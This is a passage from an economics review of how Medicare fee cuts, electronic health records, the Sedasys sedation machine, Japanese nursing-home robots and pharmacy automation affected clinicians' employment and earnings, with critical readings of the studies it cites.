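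The evidence on cataract surgery came from the surgeons' own societies. The American Academy of Ophthalmology's *2019 Advocacy Mid-Year Report* (2019) explains that the societies surveyed their members after the committee challenged the existing value. The societies later agreed to the lower figure. Surgeons had no reason to exaggerate how fast they had become, so poor surveys are unlikely to have made the 2020 cut too large.

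Surgeons argue more persuasively that time isn't the same as work. In Ophthalmology Management's *Quick Hits*, a cataract surgeon accepts that the operation takes less time than in 2000 but doubts that many colleagues would say it involves 51% less work. A surgeon who finishes in half the time may have to concentrate harder throughout. Medicare's work value is supposed to include this intensity, but intensity is much harder to measure than time. For operations that combine cataract and glaucoma surgery, Medicare adopted higher values for 2022 than it had first proposed, after societies complained that it had considered only time (ASCRS, *2022 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule Released*).

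Inaccurate values also affect doctors whose work hasn't become faster. When Medicare cuts the fee for one service, it normally puts the savings towards fees for the others, so an overvalued operation holds down what it pays for an office visit. Congress set targets for reducing overvalued services from 2016 to 2018, with any shortfall made up by lowering every fee. Medicare missed the target each year, which cost doctors about $2 billion in total. It again cited conflicts of interest in the surveys to justify the across-the-board cut of 2026.

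### Did surgeons earn less?

Pay per operation fell, but a surgeon's income also depends on how many operations the surgeon does. A surgeon in 2020 had to do 71% more cataract operations than in 1994 to receive the same number of dollars from Medicare, and about three times as many as in 1994 to keep up with consumer prices.

The national rate of cataract surgery more than quadrupled between 1980 and 1995, largely because of better and more efficient technique, according to *Examining the Impact of Certificate of Need Laws*. Many surgeons could therefore have earned more even as the fee fell. Growth levelled off in the late 1990s and early 2000s, before the population had aged, and the fee kept falling, so later surgeons had less chance of making up the difference through cataract volume alone. They could use the time saved for other work. Mitchell, Hadley and Gaskin found that a 10% cut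 in the cataract fee led ophthalmologists to provide about 5% more of other services. None of these figures measures a surgeon's income, and national volume also depends on how many surgeons share the work.

For employed surgeons, the effect depends on the contract. Suppose a hospital pays $50 per wRVU. Unless the hospital raised that rate, the 2020 revaluation lowered the surgeon's pay for a simple cataract operation from $426.00 to $367.50, or by $29,250 over 500 operations. Productivity pay makes up more than half of the average ophthalmologist's income, so the cut would have directly reduced many ophthalmologists' pay. Medicare cut some other procedures far more, such as robotic prostate removal, which went from 32.06 to 21.36 wRVUs in 2016 (*Trends in Urethral Suspension With Robotic Prostatectomy Procedures*). At $50 per wRVU, that is $535 less per operation.

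### Private insurers follow Medicare

Private insurers' fees tend to follow Medicare's, so surgeons may not escape a Medicare cut by treating more privately insured patients. *In the Shadow of a Giant* (Clemens and Gottlieb, 2017) compares what private insurers paid for surgery and for other medical care before and after a large administrative change altered Medicare's relative fees for the two. For every $1.00 that Medicare's fee moved, the private fee moved by $1.16 in the same direction. A second set of Medicare changes, which affected some areas more than others, gave a similar result.

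If private insurers pay Medicare's rate plus a percentage, a one-dollar cut by Medicare lowers private fees by more than a dollar, which would explain the estimate. By that estimate, the $97 cut to Medicare's cataract fee in 2020 would have lowered private fees for the operation by about $112. *In the Shadow of a Giant* finds that Medicare's influence is strongest where a few insurers dominate and many doctors compete, which suggests that insurers with more bargaining power are better able to hold doctors to Medicare's rates.

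### What reaches doctors' earnings

The most direct evidence on income comes from tax records. Gottlieb, Polyakova and colleagues (2025), in *The Earnings and Labor Supply of U.S. Physicians*, published the final version of the study behind the pass-through figures given earlier. Simply comparing doctors' fees with their incomes would be misleading, because doctors change what they do when fees change. The economists therefore gave each doctor a fixed mix of services, based on average billing from 2012 to 2017, and calculated how Medicare's revaluations changed the price of that mix:

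price index for a doctor in a given year = sum over services of (average number performed × relative value units that year)

The index moves only when Medicare changes a service's value. The study compared doctors of the same specialty in the same year. If Medicare cuts the fee for cataract surgery, for example, the index falls more for an ophthalmologist who does little else than for one who mostly treats the retina. If the first one's income also falls relative to the second's, the fee cut is the likely reason.

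A 10% change in the index changed earnings by 2.4% for doctors aged 40 to 55 and by 3.4% for those aged 56 to 70. Doctors personally received $62 of each extra $100 that Medicare paid. Their share falls to $25 when private insurance is included, because private fees also rise, so the same gain in earnings is measured against a larger increase in spending.

The tax study also found that doctors do more work when fees rise, which challenges the idea that they respond to lower fees by working more to protect their income. When the index rose by 10%, doctors aged 40 to 55 billed 4.4% more relative value units, not counting the increase in the values themselves, mostly by treating more patients. By the same logic, a fee cut should lead them to do less of the service. This fits part of the cataract evidence from the 1980s, since the areas with the largest cuts also had the slowest growth in operations.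 The growth in other services there is harder to explain this way, because Lee and Mitchell's figures imply that fees for those services fell by about as much as the cataract fee. Among older doctors, a 10% rise in earnings caused by higher fees lowered the chance of retiring that year by half a percentage point.

These estimates imply that the 15% fee cut for simple cataract surgery in 2020 would lower a surgeon's income by much less than 15%. For a 50-year-old surgeon who earns $350,000 and does simple cataract operations for half of their Medicare work, the cut lowers the surgeon's index by 7.5% and earnings by about 1.8%, or $6,300. The true figure for an ophthalmologist could well be higher, because the 2.4% is an average across specialties and most cataract patients are on Medicare. The method also measures the response within a few years and compares only doctors in the same specialty.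 If hospitals gradually lowered salaries for all ophthalmologists after a cut, including those who did few cataract operations, the estimate would not include that loss.

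## Electronic health records and their effect on staffing, output and wages

An electronic health record (EHR) is a digital patient chart, with the ordering, billing and decision tools built on it. Nearly all American hospitals adopted one within about ten years, and economists have studied its effect on staff more closely than that of most other hospital technologies. EHRs also resemble AI more than a blood analyser does, because they change the daily work of almost every hospital clinician. Supporters expected large savings too. In 2005, researchers at RAND, a policy institute, estimated that EHRs could save American healthcare between $142 billion and $371 billion over 15 years.

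### Who paid for the switch

The federal government paid for much of the switch to electronic health records (EHRs). The HITECH Act of 2009 provided about $30 billion in subsidies and support, according to the research review *The Impact of Healthcare IT on Clinical Quality, Productivity and Workers* (Bronsoler, Doyle and Van Reenen, 2021). A doctor could receive up to $44,000 over five years from Medicare, or $63,750 over six years from Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes. Hospitals that met the government's targets by 2011 received their full payment, and later ones lost a quarter of it for each year of delay. From 2015, Medicare paid less to hospitals that still fell short. Fewer than 10% of hospitals used EHRs before the Act. By 2014, 97% of the hospitals that reported to the government had a certified system.

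Many of those hospitals would have bought the software anyway. Glenn (2026), in *Labor Markets and Technological Change*, cites an estimate that adoption would have been only ten percentage points lower without the Act.

Dranove, Forman and colleagues (2014), whose work the review describes, found that hospitals' operating costs rose sharply just after they adopted EHRs and then began to decline. Where hospitals could easily hire IT workers, costs eventually fell below their old level. Because hospitals choose when to adopt, the economists also used factors that affect the timing but have little to do with a hospital's own finances, such as its distance from the big EHR vendors. Those estimates were less precise but showed the same pattern. *Association of electronic health records with cost savings in a national sample* (2014) found that patients cost 9.66% less at hospitals with advanced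 EHRs. But well-run hospitals may both keep costs down and adopt advanced software early, so the EHRs may not be the reason.

### Did hospitals recover the cost from pay?

No study appears to have measured the effect of electronic health records on staffing, output and wages. The closest evidence is in *The Impact of New Technology on the Healthcare Workforce*, a 2020 brief by Bronsoler, Doyle and Van Reenen that includes their own analysis of hospital staffing.

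The study used survey data on 3,648 hospitals from 2008 to 2017 and followed those that adopted electronic health records for up to six years before adoption and four years after. Adopters had already been growing more slowly than other hospitals, so a simple comparison would have made the software appear to cause the slowdown. The economists therefore fitted a straight line to each hospital's earlier figures, extended it, and measured how far the later figures departed from it. Four years after adoption, total employment and the number of nurses were each about 3% above the line. Beds increased by less than 1%, and payroll per bed stayed flat.

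So hospitals didn't cut jobs in response to the cost of an EHR, whereas White and Wu found that they did when Medicare prices fell. The subsidy may have helped. But the figures don't rule out a small effect on wages. If a hospital has 3% more employees and the same payroll per bed, its payroll per employee must have fallen by 2% or 3%. Raises may have been smaller, or the extra employees may have had lower-paid jobs. The difference could also be noise, since the employment estimate is imprecise and the brief gives no separate figure for wages.

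The method also assumes that slow growth before adoption would have continued. If the slowdown was temporary and these hospitals would have recovered anyway, the recovery would look like an effect of the EHR. Some of the trend lines may rest on only two years of data, which makes them unreliable for predicting the next four.

### Nurses in hospitals

Agha (2014) followed hospitals from 1998 to 2005, before and after they adopted electronic health records. Nurse employment and total employment each rose by just over 1%, too little to distinguish from chance.

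*Electronic medical records, nurse staffing, and nurse-sensitive patient outcomes* (Furukawa, Santanam and Shao, 2010) followed 326 California hospitals from 1998 to 2007 and found a much larger increase. In medical-surgical units, the general wards, registered nurses worked 15% to 26% more hours per patient day after their hospital reached the middle of three stages of adopting electronic records. The hourly cost of licensed vocational nurses, who have less training than registered nurses, fell by 2% to 4%.

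This is one of the few signs in the EHR literature of lower pay for a clinical job. It would make sense if the software complemented registered nurses and took over some of vocational nurses' work. However, hourly cost is an average over everyone in the job, so it can fall without anyone taking a pay cut if long-serving nurses retire or the hospital uses less overtime.

California also changed its staffing law during the study. According to the California HealthCare Foundation, the state required at least one nurse for every six patients in medical-surgical units from January 2004, and one for every five from 2005. Vocational nurses could fill only half of the required places. If a hospital had to hire many registered nurses in 2004 and installed an EHR at about the same time, the EHR would appear to have caused staffing changes that were due to the law. Agha's much smaller national estimate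 is another reason to doubt that an EHR alone adds 15% or more to nurses' hours.

The California hospitals didn't save money either. Their cost per discharge rose by 6% to 10%, because each day cost more and patients stayed longer, according to Health Imaging's *HSR*. Furukawa and colleagues found neither the shorter stays nor the lower demand for nurses that they had expected.

### Why nursing homes moved in opposite directions

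Nursing homes adopted electronic health records later than hospitals and offer simpler services, which makes the effect on staff easier to isolate. *Health Care Information Technology, Work Organization, and Nursing Home Performance* (Hitt and Tambe, 2016) compared about 304 New York State nursing homes that adopted the records at different times. Productivity rose by 1% and costs by about 2.7%, but homes that gave employees more say in decisions and problem-solving avoided the extra cost. The effect on the demand for labour was small.

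In *Does Technology Substitute for Nurses?*, Lu, Rui and Seidmann studied 2,119 nursing homes from 2006 to 2012, some of which adopted computerised order entry. Doctors type prescriptions into this part of an EHR, which sends them to the pharmacy, so nurses no longer have to decipher and copy out handwritten prescriptions or call the doctor to check them. On average, adoption had no effect on nurses' hours per resident, but licensed nurse staffing fell by 5.8% at homes that had started with high staffing for their state and rose by 7.6% at homes that had started with low staffing.

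The explanation starts with how nursing homes make money. Medicare paid around $500 a day for a resident, while Medicaid paid under $194. A home has a fixed number of beds, so it earns more by filling them with better-paying residents, and it attracts those residents with better care. In the model that Lu and colleagues use, the quality of care equals nurse hours per resident multiplied by the level of automation. The value of hiring a nurse for one more hour is therefore:

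value of an extra nurse hour = level of automation × revenue from one more unit of quality

Order entry increases automation, so each nurse hour adds more to the quality of care, which encourages the nursing home to hire. But the existing nurses' hours also add more, so quality rises before the home hires anyone. Further improvements then bring in less money because fewer low-paying residents are left to replace, which encourages the home to cut nurse hours.

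Suppose a nurse costs $40 an hour, and both kinds of home have hired up to the point where an extra hour brings in exactly $40. Order entry then makes nurses 10% more productive:

| Invented example | Low-end home | High-end home |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from an extra unit of quality, before | $40.00 | $40.00 |
| The same, after quality has risen | $38.00 | $34.00 |
| Units of quality from an extra nurse hour, after | 1.1 | 1.1 |
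| Value of an extra nurse hour, after | $41.80 | $37.40 |
| Decision at $40 an hour | Add hours | Cut hours |

The value of quality drops more at the high-end home because a 10% increase from a high level is larger in absolute terms, and because the home is closer to the most it can earn from its beds.

A low-end home with 100 residents is estimated to add about 14.5 hours of licensed nursing a day after adoption, and a high-end home of the same size to cut about 11. Hours for nursing aides, who have less training, changed less but in the same directions. Adopters also admitted 14.7% fewer Medicaid residents and their quality ratings rose by 6.9%, both of which fit the model.

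The directions of these effects are more reliable than their sizes. Homes choose when to adopt, so Lu and colleagues predicted each home's adoption from the share of local hospitals that had order entry. A plain difference-in-differences comparison gives the same pattern but much smaller effects, roughly a 2.6% increase and a 1.7% decrease. The prediction method is also valid only if local hospitals' software affects nursing homes solely by making them more likely to adopt. That would not be true if hospitals hired more registered nurses after going digital, which could draw nurses away from nursing homes.

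### A test of nurses' wages

To check for this problem, Lu and colleagues tested whether nurses' wages changed as hospitals in their state adopted order entry. They found no statistically significant change and described the estimates as small. Few other studies have tested for effects on nurses' wages.

The estimates imply that if the share of hospitals with order entry rose from zero to 100%, registered nurses would earn $2.01 less an hour and licensed practical nurses $5.31 less. For a registered nurse earning $30 an hour, that is a sizeable cut of 6.7%. The margin of error for registered nurses runs from a loss of about $4.80 an hour to a gain of about $0.80. That range includes both a serious pay cut and no change, so the result is weak evidence that wages held up.

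National wage figures are more reassuring, though they can't isolate the effect of EHRs. According to the 2020 brief by Bronsoler and colleagues, nurses' average wage stayed roughly constant relative to that of all American workers between the early 2000s and the late 2010s. In 2018, nurses earned about 40% more than the average worker. The wages of health information technicians, who manage digital records, rose more than 10% relative to those of other workers.

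Between 2007 and 2015, the median hourly wage after inflation fell for seven of the eight groups of healthcare workers in the brief, including nurses but not doctors. Most hospitals adopted EHRs during those years. But wages outside healthcare also fell in that period, which included a deep recession, so the timing is weak evidence that EHRs lowered pay.

### Transcriptionists

Medical transcriptionists, who type the notes that doctors dictate, did much worse than nurses. Both their share of US employment and their wage relative to other workers fell. Bronsoler and colleagues suggest in the 2021 review that digital records replaced transcriptionists, complemented technicians and were broadly neutral for nurses.

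The difference probably comes from how much of each job the software could do. Nurses spend 15% to 25% of their day on documentation, according to research that Lu and colleagues cite. If an EHR halved that time, a nurse would still have about 90% of the old work left, and most hospitals would have other uses for the freed time. A transcriptionist's job, by contrast, is almost entirely turning speech into a written record. That task is also the one that requires their training, so by Autor and Thompson's reasoning, losing it should lower their pay.

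EHRs were probably not the only cause, since speech recognition improved over the same period and some employers sent transcription work abroad. Employers had some choice about what happened to displaced staff. Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, had to find other jobs for the employees of its paper chart rooms.

### What doctors produced

Automation usually worries people because it might make workers too productive. Some doctors had the opposite problem with EHRs, which slowed them down.

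Bhargava and Mishra (2014) followed 87 doctors at 12 clinics that introduced EHRs at different times. After the initial disruption, internal medicine doctors produced 1% more wRVUs than before, but paediatricians produced 2% fewer and family doctors 5% fewer. Internal medicine doctors use a lot of information already in the record, so they gain when it becomes easier to find. Family doctors and paediatricians lose time because they have to enter much more information. Another study of primary care, cited in Glenn, found an 11% drop in productivity.

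A family doctor producing 5,000 wRVUs a year at $50 each would lose $12,500 a year from a 5% drop, even if the contract stayed the same. A doctor in internal medicine on the same terms would gain $2,500. Most employed doctors receive only part of their pay this way, so the typical change would be smaller. A salaried doctor who finishes records at home in the evening earns less per hour. According to an estimate in Glenn, doctors spend nearly six hours of a 12-hour day on the EHR and a little over three with patients.

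### Who left and who arrived

If an EHR makes the job worse, some doctors may leave, and employers may have to pay more to keep the rest. Glenn tested for departures using Medicare records from 2009 to 2017 for 15,465 doctors who mainly treated hospital inpatients, comparing doctors whose hospitals adopted EHRs in different years.

After adoption, doctors aged 60 and over were 20% more likely to stop treating patients, and younger ones 7% more likely. Only 3% of the doctors left clinical work at any point in the study, so these increases were small in absolute terms. Those who continued were 30% more likely to start seeing patients in an office. Doctors who changed neither their job nor their setting treated at least 20 more Medicare patients a year; the average was 331. Glenn calculates that taking over departing colleagues' patients explains only part of that increase.

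Glenn didn't measure earnings. If a doctor's salary stayed the same while the number of patients rose by 6%, pay per patient would have fallen by almost 6%. A doctor paid by output would have earned more. The patient count covers only Medicare patients, so the total workload may have changed by a different amount.

Unlike Glenn, researchers at the University of Notre Dame found no link between EHRs and doctors retiring, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Study* (2018). Basic systems kept doctors at their hospitals for longer, while advanced ones led some to move to other hospitals. The Notre Dame team used records from Florida (Medical Xpress, 2018), whereas Glenn's data are national and cover a narrower group of doctors.

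In *Health IT Diffusion and Physician Labor Supply*, Huh, Lin and Wang (2025) compared counties where hospital software spread suddenly with counties where it spread slowly or not at all. The number of hospital-based doctors per 100,000 residents rose by 10.3% in the fast-adopting counties relative to the others. Most of the increase came from early-career doctors and from areas with a shortage of doctors. Medicare reimbursement and hospital profits also rose, which Huh and colleagues interpret as a financial reason for doctors to work there.

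Both studies can be right about which doctors left and which arrived. Glenn included only doctors who had graduated before 2005, so the sample would miss many of the young doctors who arrived in the fast-adopting counties. Older doctors may retire from hospitals that younger ones are happy to join. Higher Medicare reimbursement may not mean higher pay, because an employed doctor doesn't necessarily receive the money billed for their services.

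EHRs may also have led some doctors to sell their practices and become employees. A small practice has to spread the cost of a system over few doctors, and case studies in the 2020 brief suggest that this was a major reason some practices sought a buyer. Haque (2015) found that hospitals and doctors were more closely integrated where they had adopted EHRs, though that doesn't prove which came first. An owner who sells to a hospital no longer pays for the software out of profit, but becomes an employee whose pay the hospital can renegotiate. If the sale also leaves fewer independent employers in the area, doctors have less bargaining power.

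### Higher billing

EHRs can raise revenue without saving labour. Insurers pay hospitals more for sicker patients, and software makes it easier to record every diagnosis that raises the payment. Agha found that billing rose by 1.3% after adoption. Over the following four years, medical spending on patients in the year after a hospital stay also climbed until it was 4% higher, but deaths and readmissions didn't change.

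More complete records could justify some of the extra billing. To separate honest record-keeping from exaggeration, Ganju and colleagues (2021) studied hospitals in four states, comparing those subject to a Medicare programme that audited for inflated bills with those that weren't. After computerised order entry arrived, patients appeared sicker on paper only at the hospitals without the audits. If the software had just made records more accurate, the audits should have made little difference.

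Other researchers disagree. Adler-Milstein and Jha (2014) found no significant rise in billing among EHR adopters. Gowrisankaran and colleagues (2016) found that EHRs led to more severe codes for medical patients, though not for surgical ones. But coded severity didn't rise more where severe codes brought higher payments, which suggests that EHRs made coding more accurate.

In one example of overbilling, hospital software suggested kwashiorkor as a diagnosis for patients with malnutrition and low blood protein, because that diagnosis paid well. Kwashiorkor is a rare form of malnutrition found mostly among children in sub-Saharan Africa. Federal auditors examined 217 kwashiorkor diagnoses at two American community hospitals and found that none of the patients had the disease.

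How much of this money could reach clinicians depends on where they work. A more severe diagnosis raises the fixed sum that Medicare pays a hospital for an inpatient stay, but it doesn't add to the work relative value units (wRVUs) credited to the doctor on the ward. In an office, a doctor on productivity pay would earn more immediately from a higher visit code. The same issue has come up again with AI scribes.

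### Did EHRs leave earnings unharmed?

Bronsoler and colleagues conclude in the 2021 review that the few available studies suggest "no substantial negative effects on employment and earnings". The employment finding is well supported. Agha; Hitt and Tambe; Lu and colleagues; and the 2020 analysis each used different data, and none found a drop in overall staffing, although some nurses at high-end nursing homes lost hours.

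The review's claim about earnings has much less evidence. The adoption studies in its workforce section measured staffing or wRVUs, and none is cited as a study of pay. The remaining evidence is national wage trends, which also reflect the recession, an ageing population and nurse shortages. The section doesn't mention the lower hourly cost of vocational nurses in California. Bronsoler and colleagues call the evidence on the workforce "very slim" and ask for better studies.

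The timing of adoption makes the existing studies harder to interpret. Large hospitals tended to adopt first, and small ones caught up after the subsidies began. A hospital in financial trouble might put off buying an EHR and freeze pay in the same year, which would make EHRs appear to raise wages. Another might buy one as part of a plan to cut costs, and the software would then appear to cause cuts that managers already intended.

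Even with better data on timing, comparing hospitals with and without EHRs could miss an effect on wages, because hospitals in the same city compete for the same nurses. If EHRs reduced demand for nurses across a city, wages would fall at both groups of hospitals and the comparison would show no difference. It would also miss a citywide wage increase. Most American hospitals adopted EHRs within a few years of one another, so there were soon few places left for comparison where EHRs couldn't have affected wages.

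The newer work by Glenn and by Huh and colleagues covers where doctors practise and how many patients they treat, so it doesn't show what happened to their pay. The data to find out may already exist, at least for doctors. Researchers could match the dates when hospitals adopted EHRs to the tax records that Gottlieb and colleagues used.

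## Sedation machines, care robots and pharmacy automation

A few machines have taken over part of patient care itself, whereas electronic records changed the paperwork around it. One of these machines could have replaced a highly paid specialist.

### Sedasys and the anaesthesiologist's fee

The Sedasys machine, made by a division of Johnson & Johnson, sedated patients during colonoscopies with propofol. Under US labelling, only people trained in anaesthesia should give this drug, so clinics that used it usually brought in an anaesthesiologist or a specially trained nurse. With Sedasys, the doctor performing the colonoscopy could oversee the sedation too.

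The machine measured the patient's blood oxygen, heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and responsiveness, according to the approval summary from the FDA, the US regulator of medicines and devices. It used these readings to control the sedation, sounded alarms and limited the depth of sedation.

Press reports such as the New Pittsburgh Courier's *Healthcare innovation threatens anesthesiologists* (2015) put the cost of sedation at about $2,000 per procedure with an anaesthesiologist and $150 to $200 with the machine. The real gap was probably much smaller. Americans have about 14 million colonoscopies a year, so $2,000 for each would total $28 billion, but researchers have put the annual cost of using anaesthesiologists for low-risk endoscopies at hundreds of millions of dollars. Many patients have no anaesthesiologist, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The $2,000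 looks more like a list price than what insurers paid.

The FDA rejected Sedasys in 2010 although its advisory panel had recommended approval (AORN, *FDA Rejects Sedasys Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation System*). The agency approved the machine in May 2013, but only for minimal to moderate sedation of healthy adults having a colonoscopy or an upper endoscopy (Today's Medical Developments (2013)). The Sedasys general manager said, "The indication is very narrow, which is comforting to anesthesiologists". Johnson & Johnson also agreed that an anaesthesia doctor or nurse would be on call for emergencies, so hospitals still needed some anaesthesia staff.

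The American Society of Anesthesiologists campaigned against Johnson & Johnson's sedation machine and backed down only after the company limited it to routine procedures, according to Engadget's *J&J's anesthesia-bot loses against its human counterparts* (2016). Anaesthesiologists argued that automated sedation could endanger patients. They also had income to lose, but their concern was plausible because the sedative propofol can stop a patient's breathing.

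By mid-2015 only four hospitals used Sedasys (Gizmodo Australia), and Johnson & Johnson withdrew it in March 2016. Becker's ASC Review's *J&J drops Sedasys automated sedation system* mentions poor sales, resistance from anaesthesiologists and a wider restructuring of the company's device business. These explanations are compatible, since companies that restructure tend to drop products that don't sell.

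The limit on sedation may also have hurt sales. Most colonoscopy patients ask to be put under, and an anaesthesiologist can sedate them more deeply than Sedasys could. Hospitals may also have had little to gain financially, because anaesthesiologists often bill the insurer separately. The hospital would then pay for the machine, while the insurer saved the anaesthesiologist's fee.

So few Sedasys machines were in use that they can't have had much effect on anaesthesiologists' pay in either direction. The machine's failure shows that a profession can help keep a cheaper substitute out of its market, at least when the safety concerns are serious and the buyer doesn't receive most of the savings. Pressure to cut the cost of anaesthesia continued after Sedasys failed. In April 2016, *Anesthesia Use for Colonoscopy Attracts New Scrutiny* (Ready, 2016) reported on research showing that anaesthesia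 adds risk and cost to the procedure.

### Robots in Japanese nursing homes

Japanese nursing homes have adopted care machines much more widely. Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026), in *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, studied 857 homes that answered a national survey in 2017. About a quarter had at least one robot. The most common type monitored residents, for example with a video device or a bed pad that detects when someone gets up. Others helped staff lift residents from a bed to a wheelchair.

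The government sets the homes' prices, but managers are free to set wages. All the homes in the study were non-profits, and most were nearly full. Care workers help residents eat, wash and move around. Nurses have more training and can also do clinical work. Both groups include regular employees, whose contracts have no end date, and non-regular employees, who are often part-time and receive fewer benefits.

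Homes with robots were larger and more likely to have a human resources manager, so a simple comparison of homes with and without robots would mix the effect of robots with that of good management. The economists therefore used differences in robot subsidies between Japan's 47 prefectures. From 2015, some prefectures paid part of the price of a robot, typically half, up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000). The number of robots a prefecture planned to subsidise in 2017 ranged from none to 1.16 per nursing home.

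The first step of the method uses the prefecture's plan and a home's characteristics to predict whether the home has a robot. One more planned robot per home raised the chance of adoption by 43 percentage points. The second step compares staffing between homes with high and low predicted chances of adoption. If the subsidies affected staffing only by encouraging homes to buy robots, the difference is the effect of the robots.

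Eggleston and colleagues report 28% more care workers and 39% more nurses. They estimated the effects in logarithms and read them directly as percentages, which understates large increases. The table converts the estimates exactly:

| Difference at homes with robots | Plain comparison | Using the subsidies |
|---|---|---|
| All care workers | +4% | +32% |
| All nurses | +7% | +47% |
| Regular care workers | +3% | −8% |
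| Regular nurses | +7% | 0% |
| Non-regular care workers | +8% | +189% |
| Non-regular nurses | +4% | +119% |

The subsidy estimates for regular employees were too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so all the measurable growth was in flexible jobs. Robots also made managers 26 percentage points less likely to report problems keeping staff, which about a third of all homes reported. The version published in *Health Affairs Review* in August 2026 kept these staffing results, according to Shorenstein APARC's *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*, an article from the Stanford centre where the research took place.

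### How large was the effect on staffing?

The direction is plausible, but the sizes are hard to believe. An average home had about 12 non-regular care workers, so a 189% increase would add about 23 more after the home bought a device for which the typical subsidy was at most $1,000. Revenue didn't grow measurably, so it is unclear how a home would have paid them all.

Homes may have replaced full-time jobs with several part-time ones. The survey didn't record hours, so total paid work could have stayed the same while the headcount rose. Eggleston and colleagues accept this possibility.

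The subsidies may also be a less reliable guide to the robots' effects than they seem. Municipalities drew up their plans by asking nursing homes whether they intended to buy robots. If homes in some areas wanted robots because they couldn't find staff, the plans would partly reflect the labour shortage that the method is supposed to exclude. The economists found no significant link between a prefecture's labour market and its decision to subsidise robots, and they adjusted for how severe local managers considered the shortage. But a test with about 20 variables and only 47 prefectures isn't very reassuring.

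The results also depend on adjusting correctly for the number of residents and their needs. Without that adjustment, the subsidy method showed 4% fewer care workers at homes with robots. With it, the method showed 33% more. The adjustment is reasonable, since a large home needs more staff than a small one.

*Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024), a follow-up using surveys from 2020 and 2022, found results in the same direction, but its estimates are much smaller. It tracked the same homes over time and found that employment and retention rose with robot adoption, most clearly among non-regular care workers. Doubling the number of monitoring robots was associated with about 3% more care staff, or roughly one extra person. The study doesn't use subsidies to isolate the robots' effect, so other changes at the homes could explain some of these increases.

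*Robot Adoption in Nursing Homes Is Positively Correlated With Productivity* (ITIF, 2024) reports that the number of full-time care workers fell 3% in the follow-up even as total employment grew. If a home replaces regular jobs with flexible ones, workers' average pay and benefits can fall even though nobody's wage has been cut.

### Did lighter work lower nurses' pay?

In the 2021 working paper version of the study, Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka reported lower monthly wages for regular nurses as one of their main findings. They thought a lighter workload was a likely reason. The May 2026 update includes the wage estimates only in the appendix, and the abstract of the published version doesn't mention pay. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, announced a talk that apparently described another version of the study, in which robots had little effect on wages.

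The appendix estimate, based on 1,307 nurses who were nearly all regular employees, is a 24% drop in monthly wages, with a margin of error from 12% to 33%. A nurse on the average monthly wage of 342,000 yen would lose about 81,000 yen, or $810. The large drop appears only when the economists use the subsidies, while the plain comparison shows a difference of about 1%, which could easily be due to chance.

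If the drop is real, it could mean that nurses were doing less work or getting less for the same work. In the appendix, the economists suggest that nurses at homes with robots may work fewer night-shift hours, which would lower their monthly pay but not necessarily their hourly pay. Nurses might also accept a lower hourly rate because the job had become less exhausting.

Easier retention is the best evidence that work became lighter, since a pay cut alone would probably have led nurses to leave. But the managers' answers about retention weren't specific to nurses, and the study has no turnover figures for nurses. For care workers, the estimated effect on turnover was too small to distinguish from chance, and the version presented in the Stanford talk had shown higher turnover among regular care workers.

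Care workers' pay also doesn't fit this explanation. They do much of the lifting and night-time checking that robots make easier, yet their monthly pay fell by only an estimated 3%, and that fall could be due to chance. The minimum wage can't explain why their pay didn't fall further. Care workers paid by the hour earned barely more than the minimum, 965 yen against 902, but those on monthly pay earned an average of about 276,000 yen, which employers could have cut without going below the minimum.

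If each night shift paid an extra 10,000 yen, a nurse would have to give up about eight a month to lose 81,000 yen from night shifts alone.

Alternatively, robots may have strengthened employers' bargaining position. A home that can monitor residents with sensors and fill gaps with part-time nurses depends less on each regular nurse, so it may offer smaller raises. The growth in non-regular jobs is consistent with this explanation. So is the lower share of revenue going to wages in the version presented at Stanford, though a shift towards part-time staff alone could have caused that.

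But Japanese care employers were in a weak position to cut pay. The number of job offers per applicant in care was about twice the national average, and nurses could also work in hospitals and clinics. Among homes with robots, 59% said they were trying to improve wages to keep staff, compared with 45% of other homes.

Under the monopsony formula, if e, the responsiveness of labour supply to pay, was 4 before the robots arrived, nurses earned 80% of the value of their output. To cut their pay by 24% with output unchanged, employers would have had to gain enough bargaining power to lower e to about 1.6. A few bed sensors almost certainly wouldn't lower it that much, though a merger of all the local employers might.

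Hourly pay would help show whether lower pay reflects fewer hours or a lower rate, but the appendix's estimates of it are based on only 202 nurses. In the plain comparison, nurses at homes with monitoring or communication robots earned 9% less per hour. Fewer night shifts could explain this only if nurses lost the higher rates that night work often pays. The estimate that uses the subsidies is a 6% increase, but it is too imprecise to be of much use. Managers also chose which employees' wages to report.

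A gain in employer power is therefore unlikely to explain a 24% pay cut, but lighter work doesn't explain it well either. The estimate may be too large, or wrong. Either cause could have produced a cut of a few per cent, and we couldn't tell which from these data.

### Pharmacists, chains and graduates

Pharmacists have worked with automation for longer. Machines count tablets and fill and label bottles, and some chains prepare repeat prescriptions for many stores at a central site. In *A Most Egalitarian Profession*, Goldin and Katz (2016) describe how retail chains and hospitals replaced many independent pharmacies in the United States over the previous half-century, and how standardised medicines and computerised records made it easier for one pharmacist to take over from another.

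When customers depend on a particular pharmacist, an employer will pay extra for someone who is always there. Once pharmacists could easily cover for each other, those who worked part-time lost little in hourly pay, which helped to narrow the gap between men's and women's earnings. Pharmacy was still a highly paid profession when Goldin and Katz wrote, even though workers who are easy to replace might be expected to earn less.

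Since then, pharmacists' pay has fallen behind prices. The wage surveys of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics show the change in median annual pay:

| | May 2010 | May 2019 | May 2024 | Change 2010–24, after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists | $111,570 | $128,090 | $137,480 | −14% |
| Pharmacy technicians | $28,400 | $33,950 | $43,460 | +6% |
| All US workers | $33,840 | $39,810 | $49,500 | +2% |

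Automation is unlikely to be the main cause. Technicians do much of the counting and bottling, so dispensing machines should have hurt their pay first, but it rose. The number of pharmacist jobs also grew by about a fifth, whereas machines that replaced pharmacists would tend to reduce both their jobs and their pay. A larger supply of pharmacists would lower pay and increase employment, and new pharmacy schools roughly doubled the annual number of graduates between 2000 and the late 2010s.

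The growth in graduates fits the timing of the pay loss less well. Pharmacists' pay after inflation fell by only about 2% between 2010 and 2019. Most of the loss came in the next five years, when prices rose quickly and the number of graduates had stopped growing. A surplus of pharmacists could still have contributed by letting employers keep raises below inflation without running short of staff.

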